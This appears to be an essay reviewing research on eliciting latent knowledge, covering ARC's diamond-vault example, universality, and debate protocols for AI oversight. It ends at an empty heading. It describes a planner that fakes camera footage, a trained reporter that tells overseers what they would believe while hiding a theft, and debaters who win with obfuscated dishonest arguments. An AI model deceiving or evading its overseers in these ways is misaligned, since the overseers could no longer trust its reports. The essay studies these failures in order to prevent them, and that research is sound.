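# Does eliciting latent knowledge reduce to a shortage of computation?

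## The elicitation problem and three things an overseer may lack

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The knowledge is latent because it is held in the system's internal computation and may not show in its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under oversight of varying quality, still explains the problem using ARC's contrast between a system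 that reports what it represents and one that reports what a human judge would conclude.

Overseers may be at a disadvantage only because they are slower than the machine, in which case they could work through everything it has if they had enough time and help. Or the machine may represent the world in different concepts from theirs, so that they could not work out which of its internal quantities stands for the thing they care about, however much time they had. The first problem is a shortage of resources, but more money and processors would not solve the second.

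### The guarded diamond

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that its owners cannot operate it themselves, so they train a predictor, a model that forecasts future camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People watch and judge forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best.

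The search is for footage that shows the diamond on its pedestal. The vault can produce that footage by keeping the diamond there, or by letting it be taken and leaving the camera showing a picture of it. If faking the footage is easier than protecting the diamond, the search may well settle on the fake, even if no part of the system is aiming to deceive.

A predictor cannot reliably forecast what a rigged camera will show unless something in its computation reflects the rigging. The obvious way to elicit this latent knowledge is to attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" An honest "no" gives the owners enough reason to reject the plan, even if they don't understand how the theft would have worked.

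The reporter's training data has to come from cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors suggest having a weak AI control the actuators, so that people can follow every action and any tampering is crude enough to spot. People label these easy cases and train the reporter to match the labels, hoping it will still answer honestly when a much stronger system chooses the actions.

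### Two reporters with the same score

At least two reporters would pass this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's model of the situation into human concepts and answers from that. A human simulator takes only the observations from the predictor, infers what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that belief.

The direct translator and the human simulator can give very different answers. Suppose that a person, before seeing any footage, assigns a probability of 98.9% to the diamond being safe, 1% to an open theft that leaves a bare pedestal on camera, and 0.1% to a theft hidden by a faked image. The footage shows the diamond, which rules out the open theft and leaves the other two possibilities in their old proportions, so the person's confidence that the diamond is safe rises to 98.9 / (98.9 + 0.1), or 99.9%. The predictor's input also includes the actions,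 and its internal state represents a 98% probability that the diamond is gone. Neither figure is a mistake. The person's initial odds were 989 to 1 for safety over a faked image, while the predictor's final odds are 49 to 1 against safety. Moving from the first to the second requires evidence about 48,000 times more likely under the fake than under safety, which a sequence of actions that overwrites the camera feed could easily provide. When asked for the probability that the diamond is in the room, the direct translator answers 2% and the human simulator answers 99.9%.

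Christiano's notation shows exactly where the two part. The human's world model is W = (S, P, Ω, O). Here S is the set of possible histories of the world as the human conceives of them, P a probability distribution over those histories, Ω the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O the function that gives the observation each history would produce. The AI's world model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It shares the observations and may share nothing else. A function called Answer turns a question and a distribution over human histories into a reply. An idealised human who sees the observation ω then replies to the question q with

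HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

which means: update the human's own beliefs on what the camera shows, then answer. The reply that people want from the machine is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))),

which means: update the machine's beliefs, carry the result across into human terms, then answer. (For the vault, the machine's ω includes the actions as well as the footage.) The carrying across is the work of c, a function from S′ to S called the correspondence. In an easy case c is almost trivial. Suppose that the human thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what lies at each point in space. Then c scans the points, finds the diamond and looks up which of the three places contains that point.

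The human simulator also maps S′ to S, but it goes through the observations. It takes a machine state s′, computes the footage O′(s′), and infers which human histories would explain that footage. Christiano writes this indirect map as c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). If the diamond is gone in the machine state and the camera is showing a fake, the correspondence c maps that state to the human idea of a theft with a faked image. The indirect map c\* gives a distribution with 99.9% on "the diamond is safe", because the footage suggests that to someone who has seen nothing else.

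The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training cases. On a quiet night, the footage shows the diamond in place, and both correctly answer that it is safe. After a clumsy robbery, the footage shows an empty pedestal, and both answer that the diamond has gone. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the two reporters have identical loss, the number that training tries to reduce, so nothing in the labels favours the direct translator, which is the honest one. Labelling errors can make this worse by favouring the human simulator. Suppose that the faked-image case slips into the training set and a person, trusting the footage, marks the diamond as safe. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the direct translator has a loss of −ln 0.02, about 3.9, for its correct answer, while the human simulator has a loss of about 0.001 for its wrong one. Christiano and colleagues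 mostly set such errors aside because the problem remains even with perfect labels.

### Data, computation and translation

The person in this example is 99.9% sure of something that has only a 2% probability given the predictor's state. We can't tell why from these figures alone, because three different explanations would fit them.

Suppose the overseer has seen the footage but not the log of actions. The log is short and legible. One command freezes the camera image, and the next opens the door. Once she reads it, she will agree with the predictor. This is an informational gap, in which the overseer lacks data that the predictor has, and giving her the data closes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this gap with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in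 the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the right part of the sky in September 1846 and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Galle had an observation that the others lacked. ARC's overseers have less of an informational gap because they receive the action sequence along with the video. They could also install more cameras, but the ARC team was unwilling to rely on sensors that the planner may find ways around.

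Next, suppose the overseer has the log, but it runs to millions of actuator commands, more than she can work through. This is a computational gap, because she has all the data she needs but not enough computation to draw the inference. ARC describes a small version. The vault's camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. Someone trying to fool an observer happens to think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer, looking at the same actions, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of them and concludes that all is well. An observer with time to check all hundred would have caught the plan. The search can also be much larger. If the plan depends on an encrypted message, the observer may have to try a number of keys that grows exponentially with the key's length, even though the answer still follows in principle from the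 data she has.

Suppose the overseer has a file of every value the predictor computed in making its forecast. It contains millions of numbers, labeled by position but not by meaning. Suppose also that the diamond is in the room exactly when the 38th value equals the 187th, and that the two differ in 98% of the futures the predictor samples. She can read both numbers and rerun the predictor on any input she likes. Further inference in the predictor's own variables wouldn't help her, because the predictor has already done it. She lacks c. An ontology is the set of concepts or variables that a mind or model uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch arises when the predictor's variables don't correspond to human concepts in any known way.

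Christiano and his co-authors work through one case of translation in full, using the Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor models individual cells. The inhabitants who stand in for humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they talk about objects they have learned to recognise from changes in those counts. One of these, type D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. Someone with the complete history of every cell still could not identify a D without learning that it is a particular arrangement of live cells. Once the direct translator has that definition, it can calculate the probability that a D is at a given place and time by adding up the probabilities of all cell histories that contain the arrangement there.

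The translation case is hard to classify because a patient person could plausibly find that entry by search. If a search would find c, then the overseer with the unlabelled file is short of computation, though a different computation from the one the predictor performed. But a search needs a test for success. The natural test is to try candidate functions on cases where the overseer already has the answer and keep those that fit, and c\* fits those cases as well as c does. A large part of the dispute is whether a better test exists and whether only one candidate would pass it.

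The boundaries are unclear in other cases too. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams the same camera picture and laser range readings to a human and an AI. The human can't interpret the cloud of range points, while the AI has a much better idea of the shapes around the drone. They attribute this to the AI's more precise or comprehensive model of the world. They mention extra computation in a footnote as a further possible advantage, but leave it out of their analysis. Yet a person who knew how laser ranging worked could reconstruct the shapes with pencil and paper in a few weeks, so for that person the gap is computational. A person who didn't know that the numbers were distances would have to find that out before doing any geometry.

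### The claim that only the price remains

Whether the whole problem reduces to computation depends on what information the overseer is assumed to have. The vault's predictor uses more than today's log, because its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, also carry information from the training data. In an example from ARC, repeated access to one location in memory can corrupt neighbouring memory, which can be the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this and, given such access, puts the chance of tampering at 49%. A person who notices the access but not its significance puts it at 1%. Unlimited time with today's log will not necessarily take that person from 1% to 49%. Calculation might be enough if the effect follows from physics that the person already accepts, but if the effect is a regularity that shows only in millions of earlier logs, the person needs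 those logs. In Christiano's symbols, P′ has absorbed evidence that P has not. This is a gap in information, though it can look like a difference in intelligence.

The computational reading therefore requires the overseer to have the training data or the weights. The data are more useful, because an overseer who also has the exact training procedure and enough computation can reproduce the weights from them. The weights alone provide only a summary of the data in the predictor's terms, which the overseer may have to translate before using it as evidence. It is simplest to assume the overseer has both the data and the weights.

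Two restrictions keep the claim from being hopeless or empty. The first limits the questions the reporter must answer correctly. ARC aims at narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that are already clear in human terms, so that anyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs, "Is the diamond in the room?" is a narrow question. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, the question is no longer narrow, and a strange answer need not count as a failure. The reporter also doesn't have to teach people new concepts. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. The reporter may attribute this to chance, because people had no better explanation anyway. But if machines have replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and they make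 him say that Paris is the capital of France, a reporter that attributes his answer to his schooling is plainly wrong. ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow answers suffice for safety, since people who can tell that they are alive, unharmed and free to think can leave the harder questions until later.

The other restriction is that the method must be competitive, meaning it uses little more computation than training the same model without the safety measure. ARC would like the extra computation to grow more slowly than the computation used for the original training, and requires the finished model to run about as fast and do its original job about as well. The restriction exists because somebody would probably build the ordinary vault controller if the honest one cost a thousand times as much.

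The reduction claim is that, for any trained predictor and any narrow question about a situation it has modelled, some finite amount of computation would let an amplified overseer answer as well as the predictor's knowledge allows. The overseer has the predictor's inputs, training data and weights. "Amplified" means that the overseer is a human, or a structured group of humans, with AI help and far more time and computation than any real reviewer has.

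The overseer has to learn what the predictor knows. If the predictor is 98% sure that the diamond is gone, an overseer who ends up 98% sure has met this standard, even if the diamond is still there. (ARC doesn't formally define knowledge and relies on cases where nobody would dispute that the model had it.) The claim requires only a finite computation, which might take longer than the history of science, so it could be true while the elicitation problem, which requires a competitive method, stayed unsolved. The claim does rule out any narrow question that the predictor's knowledge settles but that the people asking could not settle with any amount of work on its inputs, data and weights.

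Giving an overseer the inputs and the data closes the informational gap by stipulation, and unlimited computation closes the computational gap by definition. The claim therefore depends on the case of the overseer who holds the unlabelled file. Accepting the claim means accepting that she could calculate c from what she already has, at least well enough to answer narrow questions.

One view is that enough computation would close the gap, because a suitably organised amplified overseer could be at least as well informed as any computation up to a given size, a property called universality. A second is that differing concepts leave a gap computation cannot close, since more computing in an unfamiliar ontology yields more values without names. A third, between these, is that people could specify the right translator by describing a procedure that would find it given enough time, but that no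 one yet has a competitive way to reach it. A fourth is that the problem lies in what training selects, because rewarding answers that people can check may produce the human simulator even where the right answers are computable and the concepts are shared. Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err somewhere outside it, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. Their proof assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables and that each makes the best possible use of its own model, so the risk it establishes does not depend on ontology mismatch or a shortage of computation.

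## The view that enough computation would close the gap

The best case for the reduction predates the ELK report. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) asked whether some kinds of reasoning work well but are beyond human understanding, however many people cooperate on them. If no such reasoning exists, a large enough team could be universal and could then work out what the values in the unlabelled file stand for. Christiano's full name for this property is "ascription universality", and he presented his definition as preliminary.

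### What a computation believes

To compare an overseer with a computation, Christiano needs a way to say what each believes. He determines what the overseer, A, believes by asking A. If A answers "probably" to "Are there infinitely many twin primes?", then A believes there probably are.

We can't rely on asking an arbitrary computation C what it knows, because it may not take questions in English or answer them honestly. Christiano lists other methods. One is to assume that C is pursuing some goal and infer which beliefs would explain its actions. If a chess program gives up a knight to start an attack, we might infer that it believes the attack wins. Another is to look at what C's output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number were composite, we might say that it knows the number is prime. We can also apply these methods to one part of a program,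 or to its behaviour in one language.

One method might interpret a chess program as trying to win and another as trying to play like a human, and the two would ascribe different beliefs to it. Christiano doesn't choose between such methods, but requires a universal overseer to be better informed than the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C. In the vault example, if a human simulator is attached to the predictor, asking whether the diamond is safe gives a probability of 99.9%, while reading the predictor's state through the correspondence c gives 2%. An overseer who knew only the first figure would not be universal.

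A method of ascribing knowledge to a program is unreasonable if the method itself supplies the knowledge. A program that answers "yes" to every question is right about Fermat's Last Theorem, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied that knowledge themselves. Christiano has no precise test for this and calls it the biggest source of informality in his definition. Silly ascriptions, such as crediting an adding program with opinions on theology, do no harm because they give the overseer no real knowledge to compete with.

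### What it takes to be better informed

"Better informed" cannot mean having a more accurate estimate of every quantity, because nobody could meet that standard. Suppose two people agree about the vault until one of them learns, correctly, that a guard is off sick. The new information makes her less confident that the diamond is safe. If it is in fact safe, her estimate has become less accurate.

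Christiano therefore makes the comparison from the standpoint of a third party. Write E for the third party's expectations, E¹ for the overseer's and E² for those ascribed to the computation. E¹ dominates E², from the standpoint of E, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

The left side is the third party's expectation of X after learning some fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The right side is the estimate that the third party expects the overseer to give, in light of the same fact. The two are equal when the third party always adopts the overseer's estimate, whatever else they learn about either set of beliefs. (A "nice" property is, roughly, one that is simple to define and doesn't depend on knowing any estimate to infinite precision.)

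Let X be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it isn't. The overseer's estimate is 30% and the predictor's is 2%. Suppose the third party learns both figures and settles on 5%. The left side is then 0.05 and the right side is 0.30, so the overseer does not dominate. The predictor's figure carried information that the overseer lacked. The third party should stay at 30% only if the overseer has already taken account of whatever produced the 2%.

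This definition makes universality depend on who is assessing it. An overseer has to know every fact that the third party knows, so a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's standpoint unless he thinks that Alice knows everything he does. Even if A is universal from our standpoint, C might still trick it, although we don't expect that. Christiano accepts this limitation because people worry about AI because of an argument that something bad will happen, and a technique that defeats the argument removes that reason for worry. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief, but he doesn't see how to give one.

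No single overseer could dominate every computation, because a larger computation is always possible. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with an overseer A[C] for each computation C. In the idealised version, A[C]'s resources depend only on C's complexity. The practical version also lets A[C] use C as a hint, for instance by inspecting a network's weights and activations throughout training. The family is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

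He also wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other with a modest slowdown. One of his targets is for an overseer with a computational budget of kn to dominate the same kind of overseer with a budget of n, for some fixed k greater than 1. If k were 3, checking such a system would take three times as much computation as running it, whatever its size. This is a much stronger condition than the reduction claim by itself needs, since that claim allows any finite amount of computation.

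### A tree of people consulting one another

Christiano's usual candidate for the idealised overseer is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can pass on smaller parts. Suppose the question is whether any of a million actuator commands interferes with the vault's camera. The first person divides the log into ten parts, and each copy does the same with the part they receive. After five rounds, each person at the bottom has ten commands to read. A stronger version, max-HCH, adds a perfect search for the most useful advice.

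Nobody could employ such a tree, but repeated training might approximate it. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on these schemes, explained this procedure, called iterated amplification, on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate one person doing small tasks. The person then hands subtasks to that model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the pair working together. The second model imitates a tree of depth two, and each repetition makes the tree deeper.

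The people in the tree are also a weakness. Christiano expects some complicated inputs to make them behave badly, so he would let them see only a small, safe range of inputs. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of material at once, and the restriction would exclude that knowledge.

A universal overseer would be very useful for informed oversight, where an overseer trains a less capable agent but may still miss something the agent came across. For example, an agent asked for an original story might copy one from an obscure book, and the overseer can't search every book. If she is universal, she knows whatever the agent knows, including that it copied the story. Suppose she rewards each action a with r = E[U(a)], her own expectation of its true value. If the agent picks a₁ over a₂ because a₁ earns more, she must expect more value from a₁. Since we trust her estimates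 over our own and the agent's, we expect more value from a₁ too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Christiano's work on the subject, found this the most convincing use of universality. In his opinion, the whole problem of informed oversight is that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows, and universality straightforwardly fixes that. The argument assumes that a universal overseer is possible and that the agent keeps choosing the action she would reward most.

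### Matching a computation that simply works

Christiano tests that possibility on computations much like the vault's predictor. One such computation, C, searches for a program, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then runs f on new ones. f's record gives us reason to trust it, so the overseer can't ignore what f has learned.

The easiest case is a program that reasons by deduction from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can follow the same deductions and check how well the axioms predict the past data. Suppose she starts with odds of 99 to 1 against an axiom. The axiom assigns a probability of 0.9 to what happened in each of twenty recorded cases, while her alternative assigns 0.5. The evidence favours the axiom by 1.8 to the power of 20, or about 127,000 to 1, so her odds become roughly 1,300 to 1 in its favour. She can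 now use the axiom herself to reach the same conclusions as f. She needs the training data to do this, which is why the reduction claim assumes she has it.

Suppose f simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The overseer can confirm the physics the same way she confirmed the axiom. But the simulation may also determine whether Alice is angry with Bob, and a list of atomic positions has no entry for anger. Christiano assumes that some reasonable method would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to this computation, so the overseer has to extract them.

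He proposes that she search over bridging hypotheses, which are candidate rules for getting from low-level facts to high-level ones. Each is in effect a candidate for c. She can support a hypothesis by showing that it explains high-level facts she already has. For example, if a rule for reading speech from the motion of air molecules yields the sentence that Bob wrote down, that is evidence for the rule. She can also check a hypothesis against other constraints she knows. If it identifies a cluster of atoms as Alice, that cluster should be in one place at a time and should not pass through walls.

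This is a better test than matching people's answers, because the human simulator's indirect map c\* explains nothing in a state except its footage. A bridge that takes one group of values to be the diamond and another to be the thief's bag can explain why the two groups start changing together halfway through the night. More than one bridge may pass the test, however.

Christiano hopes that finding the bridge won't be much harder than finding f, because f already contains part of it. To answer high-level questions about people, f had to turn each question into an arrangement of atoms and turn the final arrangement back into an answer. This hope has less support in the vault case. The vault's predictor forecasts footage, so training pushes it to represent how states produce images, but doesn't require it to represent how to tell from a state whether the diamond is safe.

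The most alien of his examples is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a table of numbers, A. Row i corresponds to a property X(i), which is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, but the program doesn't record what the properties are. The entry A(i, j) represents the expected value of X(i)X(j), which is the probability that both properties hold. The diagonal entry A(i, i) therefore represents the probability that X(i) holds, and the forecast is A(0, 0).

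The program imposes constraints that any such table should satisfy. If the context shows that X(i) is true, then A(i, j) must equal A(j, j), because the chance that both hold is then the chance of X(j). If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then A(i, j) can't exceed A(i, k). The table must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that the expected square of any weighted sum of the properties, calculated from the table, is never negative. Among the tables that meet these constraints, the program picks the one with the largest log determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table.

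Suppose A(7, 7) is 0.8. On the intended reading, the program is 80% sure of something, but the overseer doesn't know what row 7 is about. Christiano has an argument that tables chosen in this way should be accurate, but he doesn't think the overseer can count on finding it. Finding it could be harder than finding f was, a version people could follow might be much longer than f, and other successful methods might have no such argument behind them. So the overseer has to learn from the record that the method works. She can easily check there that A(0, 0) is a good forecast, but she also needs a reason to trust the other entries.

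Christiano looks for that reason in simplicity. If f is complicated, the bare statement that f predicts well has a low prior probability, so a Bayesian does better by finding a simpler explanation. Under a proposed reading of the rows, the overseer might suppose either that this procedure happens to produce tables that forecast well, or that the world tends to be the way such tables describe it. The second supposition explains both why the constraints agree with facts she already knows and why the forecasts succeed, so it may be shorter than two separate explanations. In a common scheme, each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior probability, so saving 20 bits makes a hypothesis about a million times more probable at the start.

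Christiano describes this as speculative and has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers it. He hopes that the intended reading gives the simpler explanation exactly when people would accept that reading on reflection. His argument doesn't show that a rival reading, on which the entries are right only where people can check them, always takes longer to state than the intended one.

He is much less worried about computations that improve themselves than about opaque computations that just work. Suppose that f designs a new reasoning method, g, which has no track record. We trust g because we trust f. An overseer who dominates f also knows whatever reasons f had for expecting g to work, so she approaches g better informed than before. He thinks that none of the practical overseers he lists is plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

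### Do we find the beliefs or put them there?

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on Christiano's post, objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its outputs alone. He had argued earlier that the same is true of preferences, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. A chess program that loses might want to win and misjudge the position, or judge the position perfectly and want to lose. Its moves fit both explanations unless we decide in advance how irrational the program is, so in Armstrong's view we are stipulating the system's beliefs rather than inferring them.

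Christiano answers elsewhere in the same discussion that he doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. His definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, so the overseer doesn't have to pick the right one, as long as she is better informed than the system under each of them.

This meets the objection as Armstrong put it, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". In the example of the overseer with the unlabelled file, if c is simple, then reading the predictor's state through c is a reasonable ascription, and a universal overseer must know what it reveals. If c is so intricate that finding it is most of the work, someone could call the ascription unreasonable, and the overseer could then count as universal without knowing that the diamond is gone. For universality to solve the elicitation problem, the definition has to count the ascription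 as reasonable even when c is hard to find. But then saying that a slightly larger overseer suffices is a much stronger claim.

### Arguments too large to check

Even if the tree can reach the right answer in principle, someone still has to get that answer without computing the whole tree. Debate is one proposal for doing this. Two AI systems defend different answers, each round narrows the dispute to one sub-claim, and a person judges only the last and smallest claim. The original analysis of debate showed that a person with limited time could judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory but may take an enormous number of steps. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and can therefore always find the false step.

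Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long. The honest debater shows that it has prime factors by running a test that detects composite numbers and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. They found no such difference in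 the physics debates, where almost every step that the judge could check was correct in both kinds of argument.

Random checks work only if errors are common. If one step in a million is false, checking a thousand steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If an argument can fail only when at least a tenth of its steps are false, fifty checks of a failed argument will find an error more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive many errors. Debate between debaters limited to polynomial time then covers roughly the problems for which they could write out the full argument for a checker to read.

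A difference in concepts can turn into a shortage of computation. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of a claim but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts that the expert trusts partly from experience. Without those concepts, the same reasoning becomes very long. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because its tree of sub-questions can include some that the model doesn't know how to answer. Nobody can reliably tell such a tree from a sound one without examining all of it.

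This does not refute the reduction claim, since an overseer who opens every branch will find the error. But it is evidence against the hope that A[C] need be only slightly more powerful than C. The computation the overseer needs depends on the length of the argument in human terms, and it may be far greater than the computation needed to run the predictor.

### How much a better debate can save

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Suppose one of a hundred sub-claims is false and neither player knows which.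 Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, on which Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she earns almost nothing.

Under the theorem, if Alice is dishonest, some version of Bob can keep her expected reward low, on average over the questions, without using vastly more computation than she does. The bound on his size contains the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about ten billion for ten, so q has to stay small. If Alice is honest, she can secure a minimum reward, but only if she can answer all the sub-claims correctly and her argument is stable.

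An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its hundred steps has a ρ of 100. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 version.

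Alice can lose with an honest argument if it is unstable, though instability never lets her win with a dishonest one. An overseer who relied on this protocol would therefore reject true conclusions whenever the only available argument for them was unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stable arguments exist whenever the truth has enough independent evidence behind it, but they leave open how often it does in practice.

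Four of the same researchers have since quantified the effect of fragility in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, Alice loses at once if her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d levels he catches the false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Honest play is now each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not only on average.

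In a debate five levels deep, where each claim rests on a majority vote among 99 papers, reading everything would mean settling about 9.5 billion questions. If two-thirds of the papers support each claim, ρ is about 4 and a single debate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a lie, so about 5,000 debates are enough to be fairly sure of catching it. If every vote is 50 to 49, so that one wrong paper reverses it, ρ is 50 and the chance per debate falls to 1 in 312 million.

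Li and colleagues also prove that this requirement is unavoidable for any protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To be right 90% of the time, a checker needs at least 0.8ρ^d human answers, or 250 million in the example with narrow votes, even if it sees the whole tree and has an honest assistant. An overseer could do better only by using some further structure in human judgment, and it isn't clear what that structure would be.

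*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about any function computed by a circuit of size s after inspecting at most log(s) + 3 bits of the transcript. For a circuit of about a trillion gates, that is 43 bits, so the judge's reading time is not the obstacle. But the bound covers only what the judge reads, and the debaters still have to know which bits matter.

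The trade-off between robustness and efficiency also appears when no AI on the overseer's side is known to be truthful. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the checker repeatedly returns a single AI to an earlier saved state, so that its answer to one question can't depend on the others. A few checks are enough for computations whose output is robust to errors in a small fraction of the human judgments they use. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of the human, the checker needed a median of about 76 queries, while evaluating the largest circuit directly took 67 million. Efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations that use human judgments. The method also requires a written description of the computation, which an overseer facing an unfamiliar predictor would first have to produce in human terms.

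The prover-estimator theorem has another condition that matters for elicitation, which is that Bob has to know what Alice knows. Irving stated this in reply to a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, and said it is plausible if Alice and Bob are copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may steer the argument in ways that Bob can't defend against. Good incentives may also be hard to achieve in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that agents trained in prover-estimator games settled on degenerate strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information.

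Barnes, commenting on the same post, praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She hopes for a protocol that recognises when debaters could quickly find the faulty branch of an argument, as mathematicians often can with a doubtful lemma. She added that even this "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because a model may know things it can't support with an argument that humans could understand. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language from unpaired text may know what a sentence means without being able to give a short and stable argument for it.

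## The view that differing concepts leave a gap computation cannot close

The ELK report assumes much of what the universality work was meant to show. Christiano and colleagues suppose that debate and amplification succeed, because Christiano had come to think that the worst difficulties would remain even then. Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a possible, though not necessarily likely, world where it fails. In each of three rounds, the builder gives the overseer more help, but the breaker still finds a reporter that passes training and would hide a theft.

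In these rounds, the people and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, called nodes, in which each node's probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. A person's net might have nodes for "diamond", "robber" and "camera", while the predictor's nodes could stand for anything.

### An operator who knows the trick

The builder starts by having an operator run the vault by hand, try to fool an observer who is watching, and then label the case herself. In the earlier example of the camera with a hundred vulnerabilities, the operator built her plan around number 9, which the observer never thought of. She labels the case "tampered", but the observer would have labeled it "safe", so a reporter that simulates the observer now gets such cases wrong.

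A better simulator does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net instead of copying the observer's guesswork, much as a person would who had time to check all hundred vulnerabilities. It finds number 9 and passes the test. The breaker can argue that the direct translator wouldn't catch any trick that this search misses. To forecast a normal picture from a hacked camera, the predictor must have worked out the hack, and a reporter that searches about as hard can work it out too. If the predictor missed the hack, the direct translator will also miss it.

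The operator's labels make up for a shortage of computation, but they don't close the information gap left by facts that no human knows. For example, only the predictor has learned that certain harmless-looking memory accesses can corrupt the camera, so no operator could have planned an attack that uses them. An operator who hit on the right actions by accident would have been as surprised as the person watching. The surviving reporter reasons from human knowledge, so it answers that the diamond is safe.

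### Science that costs more than training

Next, the builder lets AI assistants teach people what they are missing. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people revise their picture of the world, from reading a textbook to running an experiment. They assume the assistants are honest and can do science far faster than human scientists. Once the assistants discover and explain the memory effect, the operator can use it in her own attacks and label them correctly. A reporter limited to what people knew beforehand then fails in training.

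The reporter that survives this time reasons with the best model that people could come to understand within the budget. The breaker argues that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains the predictor by repeatedly nudging its weights in whichever direction reduces its error. A nudge doesn't have to match any step in an argument that a person could follow, so gradient descent and science may need very different amounts of computation to acquire the same knowledge. The ELK report illustrates this by comparing a stronger version of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computation to train. This is only a plausible guess, and a builder might still show that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can.

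The remaining gap is computational. If training the predictor takes one unit of computation and teaching people the same facts takes fifty, an overseer with fifty units can learn those facts. That isn't competitive, but it doesn't refute the claim that the problem reduces to a shortage of computation.

### Adopting the best model

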